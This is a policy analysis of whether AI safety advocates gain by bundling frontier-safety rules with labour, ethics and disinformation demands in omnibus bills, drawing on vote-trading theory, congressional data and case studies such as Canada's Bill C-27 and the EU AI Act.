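Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that these new allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. According to the Future of Life Institute's published version of the principles, signatories only had to "agree with the spirit" of them, which is a much weaker commitment than agreeing on a bill.

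### What the signatories gave up

No signatory appears to have given up a demand. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed a text with nothing on collective bargaining, notice of job losses or retraining. The closest principles are that AI's benefits should be shared broadly and that AI should not transform work without democratic support. But the institute kept campaigning for worker protections and helped lead the letter to Congress the following month. SAG-AFTRA got no rule on digital replicas, although one principle would give people power over their personal data in training sets.

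The disinformation groups accepted a declaration that requires labels on AI content but contains no rule on election deepfakes. Its principle protecting freedom of speech made it easier for Bannon and Beck to sign. Ethics groups got no principle against discrimination. The conservative signatories accepted independent oversight and criminal penalties for executives, and got principles on family and faith in return. The Future of Life Institute had already campaigned against superintelligence, so it only had to add other groups' causes.

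The Project Liberty Institute signed with the reservation that some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy. A bill on these subjects would have to specify which companies pay for which harms and how large a company may grow. The declaration shows that the groups can endorse each other's causes, but it postpones the decisions that would force them to choose.

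Signing may still have had drawbacks for the unions. Dawn reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as doomerism. A union that appears beside the institute may find it harder to get a hearing there. By signing, the unions also endorsed a limit on the development of AI itself, and safety advocates can remind them of that when a bill comes up.

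The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of 1,004 likely voters agreed with the ban on superintelligence and 9 per cent disagreed. Respondents rated the principles separately and chose between opposing visions of AI, so the results do not show which protections they would trade away for others, or how the allies would bargain either.

### From principles to candidates

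In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon appeared together at an event called the Pro-Human Assembly and called for stronger oversight of AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, was due to join Sanders and Bannon at the event (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Sanders and Warren have long been allies of organised labour, so the safety movement's central demand, to slow AI down, now has support among the unions' political allies.

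Progressive groups then began to threaten candidates who would not commit to safety rules, as in the Guardrails Action letter that Gold reported in October. On the day of that report, the political committee Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Leading the Future, the industry's network, supported all three.

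The groups risk more by making a threat of this kind than by signing a declaration, especially when the target is a Democrat whom some of their partners may need. But the sum is less than one per cent of what Leading the Future has raised. Pressure from technology workers may have done more damage. Curi reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after they objected.

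The demands became more specific after the midterm elections in November. More than 50 groups, led by Demand Progress, ARI, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project, asked the Democratic leaders in Congress to keep allies of the big technology companies from chairing key committees. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, listed their conditions for supporting a committee leader:

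- Replace voluntary pledges with binding rules that protect workers, consumers and children from the risks of advanced AI.
- Refuse federal preemption that would wipe out stronger state laws.
- Refuse money from the industry's political committees.

The last two conditions are precise enough to check, and both concern what politicians should refuse. Only the first requires a new law, and it doesn't specify what the law would contain. A committee leader could satisfy it with rules on chatbots for children, without regulating frontier training. The groups had become more willing to use their power together, but mainly as a blocking coalition.

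To write a bill together, safety advocates and the other groups would have to settle how each group's demands fit with frontier-safety rules. The table labels a demand "overlap" if it would also help reduce catastrophic risk, "indifference" if it would neither help nor hinder, and "conflict" if it could weaken the safety rules or make them harder to pass.

| Group | Overlap | Indifference | Conflict |
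|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour** | Whistleblower protection; liability for harm; testing before use | Bargaining; notice and retraining; human review of decisions about workers; payment for creative works | Possible opposition from unions whose members build data centres, if limits on training reduced construction |
| **Ethics groups** | Disclosure of training data; liability for what models produce | Rules against discrimination; protection for workers who label data | Publication of model architectures; refusal by some groups to support any law that treats extinction as a priority |
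| **Disinformation groups** | Slight: watermarking rules would bind many of the same developers, but for a different harm | Labels on political advertisements; rules on sexual deepfakes | Bans on political content and duties to remove it, which could cost a bill Republican votes |

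## How adding provisions changes a bill's chances

Most of what unions and disinformation groups want would neither help nor hinder frontier-safety rules, so legislators can trade votes on them. An omnibus bill combines many such trades, because legislators have to accept the other clauses to get the one they want. Whether bundling gets a safety clause passed depends on how many votes each clause gains or loses for the bill, on the legislature's procedures, and on what negotiators cut before the final vote.

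### Vote trading

In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) identify a weakness of majority rule, which is that it gives weak preferences as much weight as strong ones. If 51 members of a legislature mildly dislike a measure and 49 badly want it, the measure fails. But if the 49 win over two opponents by offering them something on another subject, it passes, and everyone who took part in the trade is better off. Trading changes the result only when the minority cares more than the majority, because otherwise the majority can match any offer.

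Their main example is a township of 100 farmers. Each local road serves only four or five of them, but all 100 pay for repairs through their taxes. If they vote on one road at a time and consider only their own interests, they never repair any. So 51 of them agree to repair one another's roads, and the other 49 have to help pay. Since the 51 pay only about half the cost, they choose more repairs than they would if they paid all of it. Their agreement is also unstable, because the 49 can win over two of the 51 by promising them excellent roads. In the end the farmers make many overlapping deals, and the township spends more on each road than the people living along it would think worthwhile.

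Safety advocates resemble a group of farmers on one road in that they are few and want one thing very much. But each outsider in the township pays only a little and has little reason to fight, whereas a frontier-safety law puts most of its costs on a few large developers. Those developers can make offers of their own. They could accept a union's clause if its backers dropped the frontier rules, which is the danger Leicht warned about.

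This instability is a general feature of vote trading. *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (Koehler, 1975) proved that legislators can gain from trading votes only when their preferences produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. So in principle, someone can always break up a package built on trades by proposing a different one.

Trades can also hurt the people who make them. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that each trade can benefit the traders at the expense of everyone else, so when all members trade, all of them may end up worse off. Riker and Brams thought occasional trading was probably good for society, but systematic trading could produce this paradox.

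In a hypothetical legislature, three equal blocs support labour, ethics and safety groups respectively, and each wants to pass two clauses. A clause needs the votes of two blocs to pass. If it passes, it gives its own bloc 4 points and takes 3 points from each of the others. Without vote trading, all six clauses fail, but any two blocs can each gain a point by voting for one of the other's clauses.

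| Trade | Labour bloc | Ethics bloc | Safety bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour and ethics** | +1 | +1 | −6 |
| **Ethics and safety** | −6 | +1 | +1 |
| **Labour and safety** | +1 | −6 | +1 |
| **Total** | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The losses arise because the blocs dislike each other's clauses. If each bloc were indifferent to the others' clauses, it would gain 8 points and lose nothing. A safety advocate who sees deepfake rules as a threat to free speech has more reason to worry about this paradox than one who has no opinion on them. Requiring a larger majority does not necessarily prevent the paradox, since *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Uslaner and Davis, 1975) finds that it can occur even when decisions must be unanimous.

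Putting all six clauses in one bill offers some protection, because every bloc can see that it would lose 4 points overall and can vote no. But this only works if legislators know what the bill contains. Senator Robert Byrd said of a huge 1998 spending bill, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity," as quoted in *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001), a study of omnibus bills in Congress.

In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2021) reviewed the theory and related experiments, including work on bundling several issues in one bill, and concluded that vote trading is typically inefficient. Their conclusion is about the welfare of voters as a whole, so an inefficient trade can still give safety advocates the law they want.

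### Counting votes

Suppose a narrow safety bill has 40 votes in a 100-seat chamber, and its sponsors add a clause on workers' rights, then one on disinformation.

| Bill | Votes gained | Votes lost | Total | Enough at 51? | Enough at 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety only** | – | – | 40 | No | No |
| **Safety and labour** | 15 | 3 | 52 | Yes | No |
| **Safety, labour and disinformation** | 5 | 8 | 49 | No | No |

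The bill would fail without the labour clause, but passes with it if a simple majority is enough. Adding the disinformation clause then brings in another ally but causes the bill to fail, because more members withdraw their support than add it. A bill can gain allies with every clause and still fail, because passage depends on the net change in votes and the number needed.

With 52 votes, the bill has only one to spare. Any two supporters who threaten to leave can demand a concession, just as the 49 excluded farmers could offer one. That concession might be a weaker safety clause. If the threshold is 60, the sponsors still need eight more votes after adding the labour clause, and they might have to weaken both clauses to get them.

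The table also assumes that each clause has a fixed effect, whereas in a real legislature the effects depend on one another. Some members who support the bill because of the labour clause might drop their support over the disinformation clause. The disinformation clause might also lose more votes for a narrow bill with strong Republican support than for one that most Republicans already oppose. Sponsors therefore have to ask members about the whole package.

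Endorsements are also a poor substitute for this kind of count. If a union mostly influences legislators who would have voted for the safety bill anyway, its support adds few votes. New votes don't help if the bill already has enough to pass. SB 1047 passed both chambers of the California Legislature comfortably, so a labour clause could have saved it only by persuading Governor Newsom not to veto it.

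### Why omnibus bills in Congress usually pass

Omnibus bills in Congress have usually become law. Krutz examined 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994 and counted a bill as omnibus if it was unusually long and covered either at least three broad policy areas or at least ten narrower ones. Of the 242 omnibus bills, over 98 per cent became law. He also followed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Congressional leaders attached 511 of them to omnibus bills, and 98 per cent of those 511 became law, compared with 28 per cent of the rest.

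Most omnibus bills are built around what Krutz calls a nucleus, a measure with wide support, such as a budget that Congress has to pass, and party leaders then choose what to attach to it. The gap between 28 and 98 per cent therefore does not show how much adding clauses raises a bill's chances. The omnibus bill that Rob Wiblin proposed after SB 1047 had no nucleus, so even if it had been as long and varied as the bills Krutz studied, it would have lacked the part that made members vote for them. The success rate Krutz reports for attached bills also follows from the success of the packages that carried them, so it is a poor guide to how often negotiators remove a clause before a package passes.

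Krutz then analysed which bills leaders attach to omnibus bills. The table gives the largest effect, in percentage points, that each characteristic could have on a bill's chance of being attached, if that chance was otherwise 50%.

| Characteristic of the bill | Change in its chance of attachment |
|---|---|
| **The president opposed it** | +39 |
| **Its subject was split among more committees than average\*** | +36 |
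| **It faced opposition in Congress** | +30 |
| **It was on the majority party's agenda** | +27 |
| **It brought benefits to particular districts** | +23 |
| **Its sponsor belonged to the majority party** | +19 |
| **It was more prominent than average\*** | −44 |

\* By one standard deviation, a common measure of how much bills differ from the average.

A frontier-safety bill would match some of this profile, because it would face opposition and several committees could claim AI as their subject. But a bill as prominent as SB 1047 would be hard to attach to a package. Krutz thought members want to debate large changes openly and would punish leaders who hid them in a package. He doubted that leaders would ever have attached Bill Clinton's health care reform plan to a budget bill. They did attach many smaller health measures, including a 1986 rule that lets people keep their employer's health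 insurance for up to 18 months after leaving a job. Similarly, a licence for training frontier models would probably be too controversial to attach, while a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might not be.

Congress has relied on attachments even more since then. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Congress passed between 300 and 400 laws in both 2019–20 and 2021–22, and these laws contained more than 1,000 other bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) found that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. It also found that lawmaking looks less partisan and less dominated by senior members when these "hitchhiker" bills are counted, which is encouraging for a group whose sponsors lack seniority.

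The best bills to add provisions to are must-pass bills, which Congress cannot easily let fail. Examples include large spending bills and the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy for the armed forces and which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* compared omnibus bills to the last train out of the station, with people inside and outside Congress trying to get their baggage aboard.

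Safety advocates who wanted to attach a small safety clause to the defence bill would mainly have to persuade party leaders and the members of a few committees, who may be swayed more by national security arguments than by the size of a coalition. They would not have to support anyone else's AI rules, as they would in an omnibus AI bill with unions and ethics groups. But companies and other opponents can use the defence bill for their own purposes too, and a clause that few people notice when it is added will also have few defenders if a negotiator wants to remove it.

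### Committees, thresholds and vetoes

Before a bill reaches a vote, it usually goes to the committees that deal with its subject. If sponsors add rules on jobs and elections to a safety bill, more committees may claim the right to review it, and each can demand changes or block it by not acting. But combining measures can also help party leaders avoid committee negotiations. In 1982, an airport development programme needed the cooperation of five House committees and four Senate committees. Leaders avoided most of the negotiations by attaching the programme to a popular tax bill.

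Strong party leaders can pass a very broad bill by a large margin, as they did with the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. They coordinated the work of fourteen House committees and nine Senate committees, and the final votes were 376 to 45 and 85 to 11. The bill had so many supporters partly because almost every member liked something in it. By contrast, the Smoot–Hawley tariff of 1930 went through a single House committee and passed the Senate by only two votes. An alliance of advocacy groups cannot direct committees as party leaders can, so it would need those leaders to adopt its bill.

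In the United States Senate, opponents can block a vote on most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. For a party with fewer than 60 seats, a clause that wins over its last few doubtful members does little good if it drives away the other party's moderates. Some budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote requirement under a procedure called reconciliation. But the Byrd rule is meant to exclude other subjects from these bills, and senators need 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks it. A requirement to test frontier models would be hard to present as a budget measure.

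A president can veto a policy provision only by vetoing the whole bill. In 1985 and 1986 President Reagan promised to veto a bill that would have kept the Small Business Administration in existence. Congress put the measure in an omnibus bill that also contained things he wanted, and he signed the omnibus bill. Krutz found that Congress had the upper hand over the president more often on omnibus bills than on other major bills, although the two shared control of most omnibus bills.

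California's governor can strike individual spending items from a bill, but not an AI rule. Combining SB 1047 with the actors' bill on digital replicas would have saved SB 1047 only if Newsom cared more about pleasing the actors than about stopping the safety rules. If he had vetoed the combined bill, the actors would have lost a law they were about to get.

### Single-subject rules and severability

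California's constitution also limits what legislators can combine in one bill. Under Article IV, "A statute shall embrace but one subject, which shall be expressed in its title." Most states have a similar rule, although New York's covers only private and local bills. The federal Constitution has none, which is one reason Congress can put almost anything in a spending bill.

California's courts interpret "one subject" generously, requiring only that the parts of a bill be reasonably related to one another or to a common purpose. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), however, the state's supreme court found that a bill accompanying the budget broke the rule, because its many provisions had little in common except their connection to state finances. The court also ruled that the governor had no power to strike a welfare provision from the bill, as he had tried to do.

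A Californian omnibus bill on AI would probably be easier to defend than that budget bill, since all its clauses would concern one technology. But opponents could argue that tests for biological weapons, pay for actors and labels on political advertisements have only the label "AI" in common. The outcome would be uncertain, and the opponents' argument would get stronger with every clause that was mainly about something else, such as notice before layoffs. Sponsors could avoid the problem by introducing several bills and asking their allies to support all of them, but they would lose the main advantage of an omnibus bill, because the governor could then sign only the bills he liked.

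Courts can also change a bargain after the bill has passed. If one provision of a law is unconstitutional, a court can often strike it and leave the rest in force. Legislators commonly include a severability clause to say that they want this. If they don't, a court may consider whether the rest of the law can work without the struck provision and whether the legislature would have passed the rest on its own.

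Severability matters when the partners in an alliance face different legal risks. Rules on political deepfakes are vulnerable to free-speech challenges, as California has found. If the clauses of an omnibus AI law are severable, a court could strike down the deepfake rules and leave the safety rules standing, and the disinformation groups would have used their influence to pass a law that gave them nothing.

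To prevent this, the disinformation groups could insist that the clauses stand or fall together, which would give every partner a reason to defend the others' clauses in court. But safety advocates could then lose their rules over a dispute about campaign videos, so they would do better to insist on severability, which lets the remaining clauses survive if a court strikes one down. If the disinformation groups refused, safety advocates would have to weigh the votes those groups bring against the risk of losing the whole law in court.

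### What the safety clause is worth

A bill's chance of passing is only part of what safety advocates need to know. They also need to estimate the chance that their clause will still be in the bill when it passes. Multiplying the two gives the clause's chance of becoming law. Here are some invented figures:

| | Bill passes | Clause survives if the bill passes | Clause becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
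| **Narrow bill** | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| **Omnibus bill** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The omnibus bill is twice as likely to pass as the narrow bill but slightly less likely to deliver the safety clause. It becomes the better choice only if the clause's chance of surviving in it is above 0.45, which is the narrow bill's 0.225 chance of delivering the clause divided by the omnibus bill's 0.5 chance of passing. If the alliance could raise the omnibus bill's chance of passing to 0.6, a survival chance above 0.375 would be enough. The clause might not survive in a narrow bill either, because a governor or legislature can remove the bill's strongest rule and pass the rest, as happened to the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models.

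The two chances also affect each other. If companies would accept the rest of an omnibus bill without the safety clause, the bill can be very likely to pass because its sponsors are willing to drop that clause. Advocates who look only at the bill's chance of passing would then make the wrong choice.

Support in both chambers does not guarantee that a provision will become law either. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman, 2006) found that conference committees, in which members of the House and Senate reconcile their versions of a bill, increasingly removed provisions that both chambers had passed and added others that neither had. Congress almost always enacted the result. Party leaders now settle many of these differences in less formal talks, so safety advocates would need someone in the final negotiations who would rather delay the bill than lose their provision.

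Unions can make the same calculation. Suppose a labour clause has a 0.9 chance of surviving in either kind of bill, and the union's own bill has a 0.6 chance of passing. The clause's chance of becoming law is 0.54 in the union's bill and 0.45 in the omnibus bill, so the union should stay out. It would gain by joining only if its own bill had less than an even chance of passing. The groups that gain most from an omnibus bill may therefore be the politically weakest, such as ethics groups whose own bills keep failing.

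The basic calculation leaves out three effects that safety advocates should care about. The other clauses may be good or harmful in themselves. Negotiators may keep the safety clause but weaken its wording, for example by replacing an outside audit with a company's own report. And a bill with more subjects and more committees may take longer to pass. If a strong safety clause that takes effect on time is worth 1 point, the narrow bill is worth 0.225 points on average. The next table changes one assumption about the omnibus bill at a time, keeping its chance of passing at 0.5 and the clause's chance of surviving at 0.4.

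| Assumption about the omnibus bill | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety clause only** | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| **Other clauses are worth 0.1** | 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1) | 0.25 |
| **Other clauses do 0.1 worth of harm** | 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) | 0.15 |
| **Weaker wording removes a fifth of the safety clause's value** | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| **Delay removes a tenth of its value** | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.18 |

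People who agree on every forecast about the legislature could still recommend different bills, because fairly small differences in how they judge the other clauses are enough to change which bill they prefer. Someone who values protections for workers could rationally prefer the omnibus bill even though it gives the safety clause a lower chance of passing. Someone who shares Dean Ball's fear of needless paperwork would prefer the narrow bill by a wider margin than in the basic calculation.

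The harm from delay depends on how soon dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them in 20 years may lose very little by waiting another year for a stronger coalition. For someone who expects them within two years, a law that takes effect a year late could lose at least half its value, and the omnibus bill in this example would then be worth no more than 0.10.

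## What happened to earlier technology bills that combined many issues

Krutz's figures on omnibus bills show how often whole packages pass, but not what happens to a single clause during bargaining or later in court. Five technology bills from the United States, Canada and the European Union provide some evidence on this. This section asks why lawmakers combined the subjects in each bill, whose support they gained or lost, and which clauses survived. Rob Wiblin proposed that advocacy groups draw up a joint list of demands. That did not happen with any of the five bills, so each tests only part of his idea.

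### Indecency rules in a telephone law

Congress wrote the Telecommunications Act of 1996 mainly to increase competition in local telephone service, television and broadcasting. Six of its seven titles came out of long committee hearings, according to the Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Members added the provisions of the seventh, the Communications Decency Act, after the hearings or during floor debate. An amendment by Senator James Exon made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison.

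Some members of the House thought parents could already protect children with filtering software, and offered a substitute for Exon's amendment. Congress enacted both. The substitute, now known as Section 230, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A New York court had treated Prodigy, an online service, as a publisher in 1995, when it ruled that the company could be liable for a user's message about an investment firm.

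Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Senate had gone in "willy-nilly", with about an hour of debate and no hearing. He voted against the whole act because he thought it too broad, according to the Free Speech Center's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union (1997)*. Only four other senators joined him, and the House approved the final text 414 to 16. With margins like these, the telephone provisions would almost certainly have passed without the indecency rules, so supporters of those provisions needed the combined bill far less than Exon's side did.

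Twenty plaintiffs sued on the day President Clinton signed the act, and 27 more followed, including Apple, Microsoft and America Online. In June 1997 the Supreme Court held that the indecency rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court accepted that Congress had a legitimate interest in protecting children, but found that the rules suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. Speed had helped the rules through Congress, but it left no detailed findings or hearings on the problems they raised. This made the court especially unwilling to accept such a broad restriction.

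The court used the act's severability clause to cut the words "or indecent" from one section, leaving a ban on sending obscene material to minors. The section on "patently offensive" displays became unenforceable. Section 230 and the telephone provisions were not at issue in the case and stayed in force. Exon's opponents had failed to keep his amendment out of the bill, but they had added Section 230, which outlasted the amendment's indecency rules by decades. A company that can't remove a safety clause from an omnibus AI bill might likewise try to add a clause that benefits it, such as protection from lawsuits.

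### California's deepfake laws in court

In September 2024, Newsom signed three separate California bills on election deepfakes, and a federal judge later used Section 230 to strike one of them down. The National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) describes all three. AB 2355 requires political committees to label advertisements that AI has generated or substantially altered. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-made content about elections, and let almost anyone who received it sue. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label such content around elections.

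Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued on the day Newsom signed the bills. About two weeks later, Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 while the case continued, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). He struck it down in August 2025, finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (quoted in *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, Daily Journal, 2025).

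AB 2655 fell the same month for a different reason. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that Section 230 preempted the law. Elon Musk's company X was among the challengers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported that Judge Mendez said in court that he could not save part of the law by severing the rest, because all of it was preempted. An appeal was pending in July 2026.

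The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so courts could strike down a broad ban on deceptive political content in either a federal or a state bill. States can't override Section 230 because it is a federal law, but Congress can amend it, as it did in 2018 to allow more lawsuits and prosecutions over sex trafficking. Disinformation groups that want to impose duties on platforms therefore have a better legal reason to back a federal omnibus bill than a Californian one.

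Narrower drafting lowers the risk but gives those groups less of what they want. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, supporters of candidate Spencer Pratt made AI videos that showed him as a Jedi and as Batman. The labelling law didn't apply to them because they weren't a political committee, and the court had already blocked AB 2839. Arizona requires creators to label deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election, with an exception for satire and fines that start at $10 a day. The National Law Review article recommends Arizona's law as a model. A law with fines that small might survive a challenge but still not deter a well-funded campaign.

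Courts can also block a law's legally weak clauses and let the stronger ones take effect. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the region that includes California lifted most of an injunction against the state's design code for children's online services, but found some terms, such as the "best interests of children", too vague to enforce, according to *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief in support of the law, which is a reason for some caution about her optimism for similar laws.

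Frontier-safety clauses carry their own legal risks. In November 2026 the same appeals court ruled 2–1 that California probably can't force companies to publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* explains that the judges objected to making companies publish predictive and subjective judgements. They allowed the state to require factual reports of a company's own emissions. A developer could use the first part of that ruling to challenge a duty to publish its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. A duty to report test results or incidents looks safer, because these are facts.

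### A TikTok law inside a foreign-aid package

In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The bill then stalled in the Senate, where Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell would not commit to a quick vote.

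House Speaker Mike Johnson was preparing aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan at the time. He divided the aid into three bills so that members who opposed helping one country could still vote for the others. A fourth bill contained the TikTok measure, sanctions and a plan to seize Russian assets. The House passed each bill on 20 April, then sent all four to the Senate as one package worth about $95 billion. The Senate approved it 79 to 18 three days later, and President Biden signed it the next day.

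Under this arrangement, House members voted on the measures separately, but senators had to vote on the whole package at once. A senator with doubts about the TikTok measure could oppose it only by also voting against military aid that had already been delayed for months. As a concession, the measure's sponsors also extended ByteDance's deadline from about six months to nine, with a possible three-month extension, and Cantwell then supported the law.

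Krutz found that leaders seldom attach prominent bills to larger packages, and few technology bills have been as prominent as this one. But it already had a large bipartisan majority in the House. The foreign-aid package got it past a delay in the Senate and did not have to create a majority for it. The sponsors also didn't need an alliance with supporters of Ukraine, because party leaders combined the bills. A frontier-safety bill with similar support could be attached in the same way, but this method would probably do little for a bill that lacked a majority.

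ByteDance argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in January 2025. Three days later, Donald Trump returned to office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He renewed that order several times while he negotiated a sale. In January 2026, ByteDance handed control of most of TikTok's American business to a joint venture with mainly American investors. An AI law that relies on an attorney general to enforce it could be delayed in the same way if the next president or governor dislikes it.

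### Canada's Bill C-27

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. One part would have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses, and another would have created a tribunal with power over the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. The third part was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made companies with "high-impact" AI systems assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose important information about the systems. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, many people were surprised to find AI rules in a privacy bill, and the government had hardly consulted anyone about them.

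Peter Julian of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) asked the Speaker of the House of Commons to let members vote on the AI part separately, and the Conservatives agreed. The government replied that all three parts protected Canadians' privacy, including from AI, and that members could not judge the risks properly by looking at the parts in isolation. The Speaker accepted that the parts had a common theme but found almost no connection between their texts (openparliament.ca, 2022). The AI part referred to the rest of the bill only once, to borrow a definition of "personal information". He therefore ordered two votes at second reading, the stage at which members approve a bill in principle.

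Members voted separately on the bill's two portions in April 2023, but they approved both and sent them to the same committee, so the bill stayed together. One recorded vote was 205 to 109, with only the Conservatives opposed, according to openparliament.ca. A Green member had warned that a separate vote was not "good enough", because the committee might not be able to study the AI rules on their own (openparliament.ca, 2022).

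The committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 written submissions, according to Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*. Much of the criticism came from the kinds of groups that Wiblin wanted in an alliance:

- The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the government to start again from the rights of workers and the public.
- Writers, directors, composers and publishers said the act would not protect them from generative AI.
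- Amnesty International and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund thought it did too little for racialised communities, women and gender minorities.
- The Assembly of First Nations warned that it would probably sue, because the government had not consulted First Nations.

Attard-Frost found in government records that officials had developed the act mostly in private, with selected industry representatives. The bill therefore covered many subjects but had no broad coalition behind it. Ministers had chosen the subjects themselves, so the unions and rights groups had no clause of their own to defend. The government proposed amendments in November 2023, but the Canadian Union of Public Employees still called the framework deeply flawed.

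Opposition members tried several times to split the bill. In June 2023 the Conservative Rick Perkins asked the House to divide it into three (openparliament.ca, *Instruction to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*). A motion that November would have separated the AI act from the two privacy acts (openparliament.ca, 2023). The NDP's Brian Masse proposed the same division on 10 December 2024, hoping to save the privacy half before Parliament ended.

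*House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (openparliament.ca, 2024) records the debate. Masse said members had proposed more than 240 amendments, and that both the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association wanted the subjects separated. Business and civil-rights groups could agree on splitting the bill even though they wanted different privacy rules. Kevin Lamoureux, speaking for the government, warned that if the House split the bill, one half might never pass. Time ran out before members could vote on the motion.

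Less than four weeks later, on 6 January 2025, the Governor General prorogued Parliament on Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice. That ended the session, so Bill C-27 lapsed.

The AI act and the privacy reform each had a serious problem, and combining them in one bill meant that either problem could stop both. One member said he disliked the bill mainly because of its AI rules, but according to Masse, the committee was stuck on the privacy tribunal by the end. The lawyer Wendy Wagner points out that separate bills on cyber security and online harms died on the same day as the combined bill. A separate privacy bill might also have died in January 2025, though it would have had a better chance of passing in the two and a half years before then.

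The government's next attempt, a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 as Bill C-36, left out both the AI act and the tribunal. Mondaq's *Ottawa Tables Long-awaited Federal Privacy Reform Legislation* called the separation of privacy from AI deliberate. The bill still requires companies to be open about automated decisions. Safety rules for AI platforms went into a different bill, according to Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use*. Bill C-36 was still at second reading as of 16 November 2026 (McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026)), so separating the subjects has not yet produced a privacy law either.

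### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and regulated "high-risk" systems much as the European Union regulates machinery or medical devices. It required companies to manage risks, keep records and check that a system met the rules before selling it. High-risk uses included hiring, credit, education and policing, which are among the main concerns of labour and ethics groups. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which don't have one intended use.

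The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that gap hard to defend. The Future of Life Institute had already lobbied for the act to cover general-purpose systems. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief arguing for the same change, signed by Timnit Gebru and other critics of the industry. That June, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of these systems to its version of the act. Safety advocates and ethics groups wanted these duties for different reasons, as in the incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas recommend.

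The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Two young AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were lobbying against binding rules. The Parliament's representatives walked out of one meeting that month.

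The objection could have defeated the law. To pass a law, the Council usually needs the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries have almost half the population, so they needed only one more government to form a blocking minority. If the talks had continued past the European elections of June 2024, a new Parliament might have had different priorities.

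After three days of talks, the two sides reached a deal on 8 December. It kept binding duties but placed the heaviest ones on few developers:

| Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| **All general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones** | Technical documentation; a policy for complying with copyright law; a public summary of the training data |
| **Models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training computation** | All of the above; tests of the model; reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; protection against theft and attack |

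The threshold for the second group is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, so the EU's law covers more models. But the law does not require a government licence before training, and developers can use a code of practice to show they comply.

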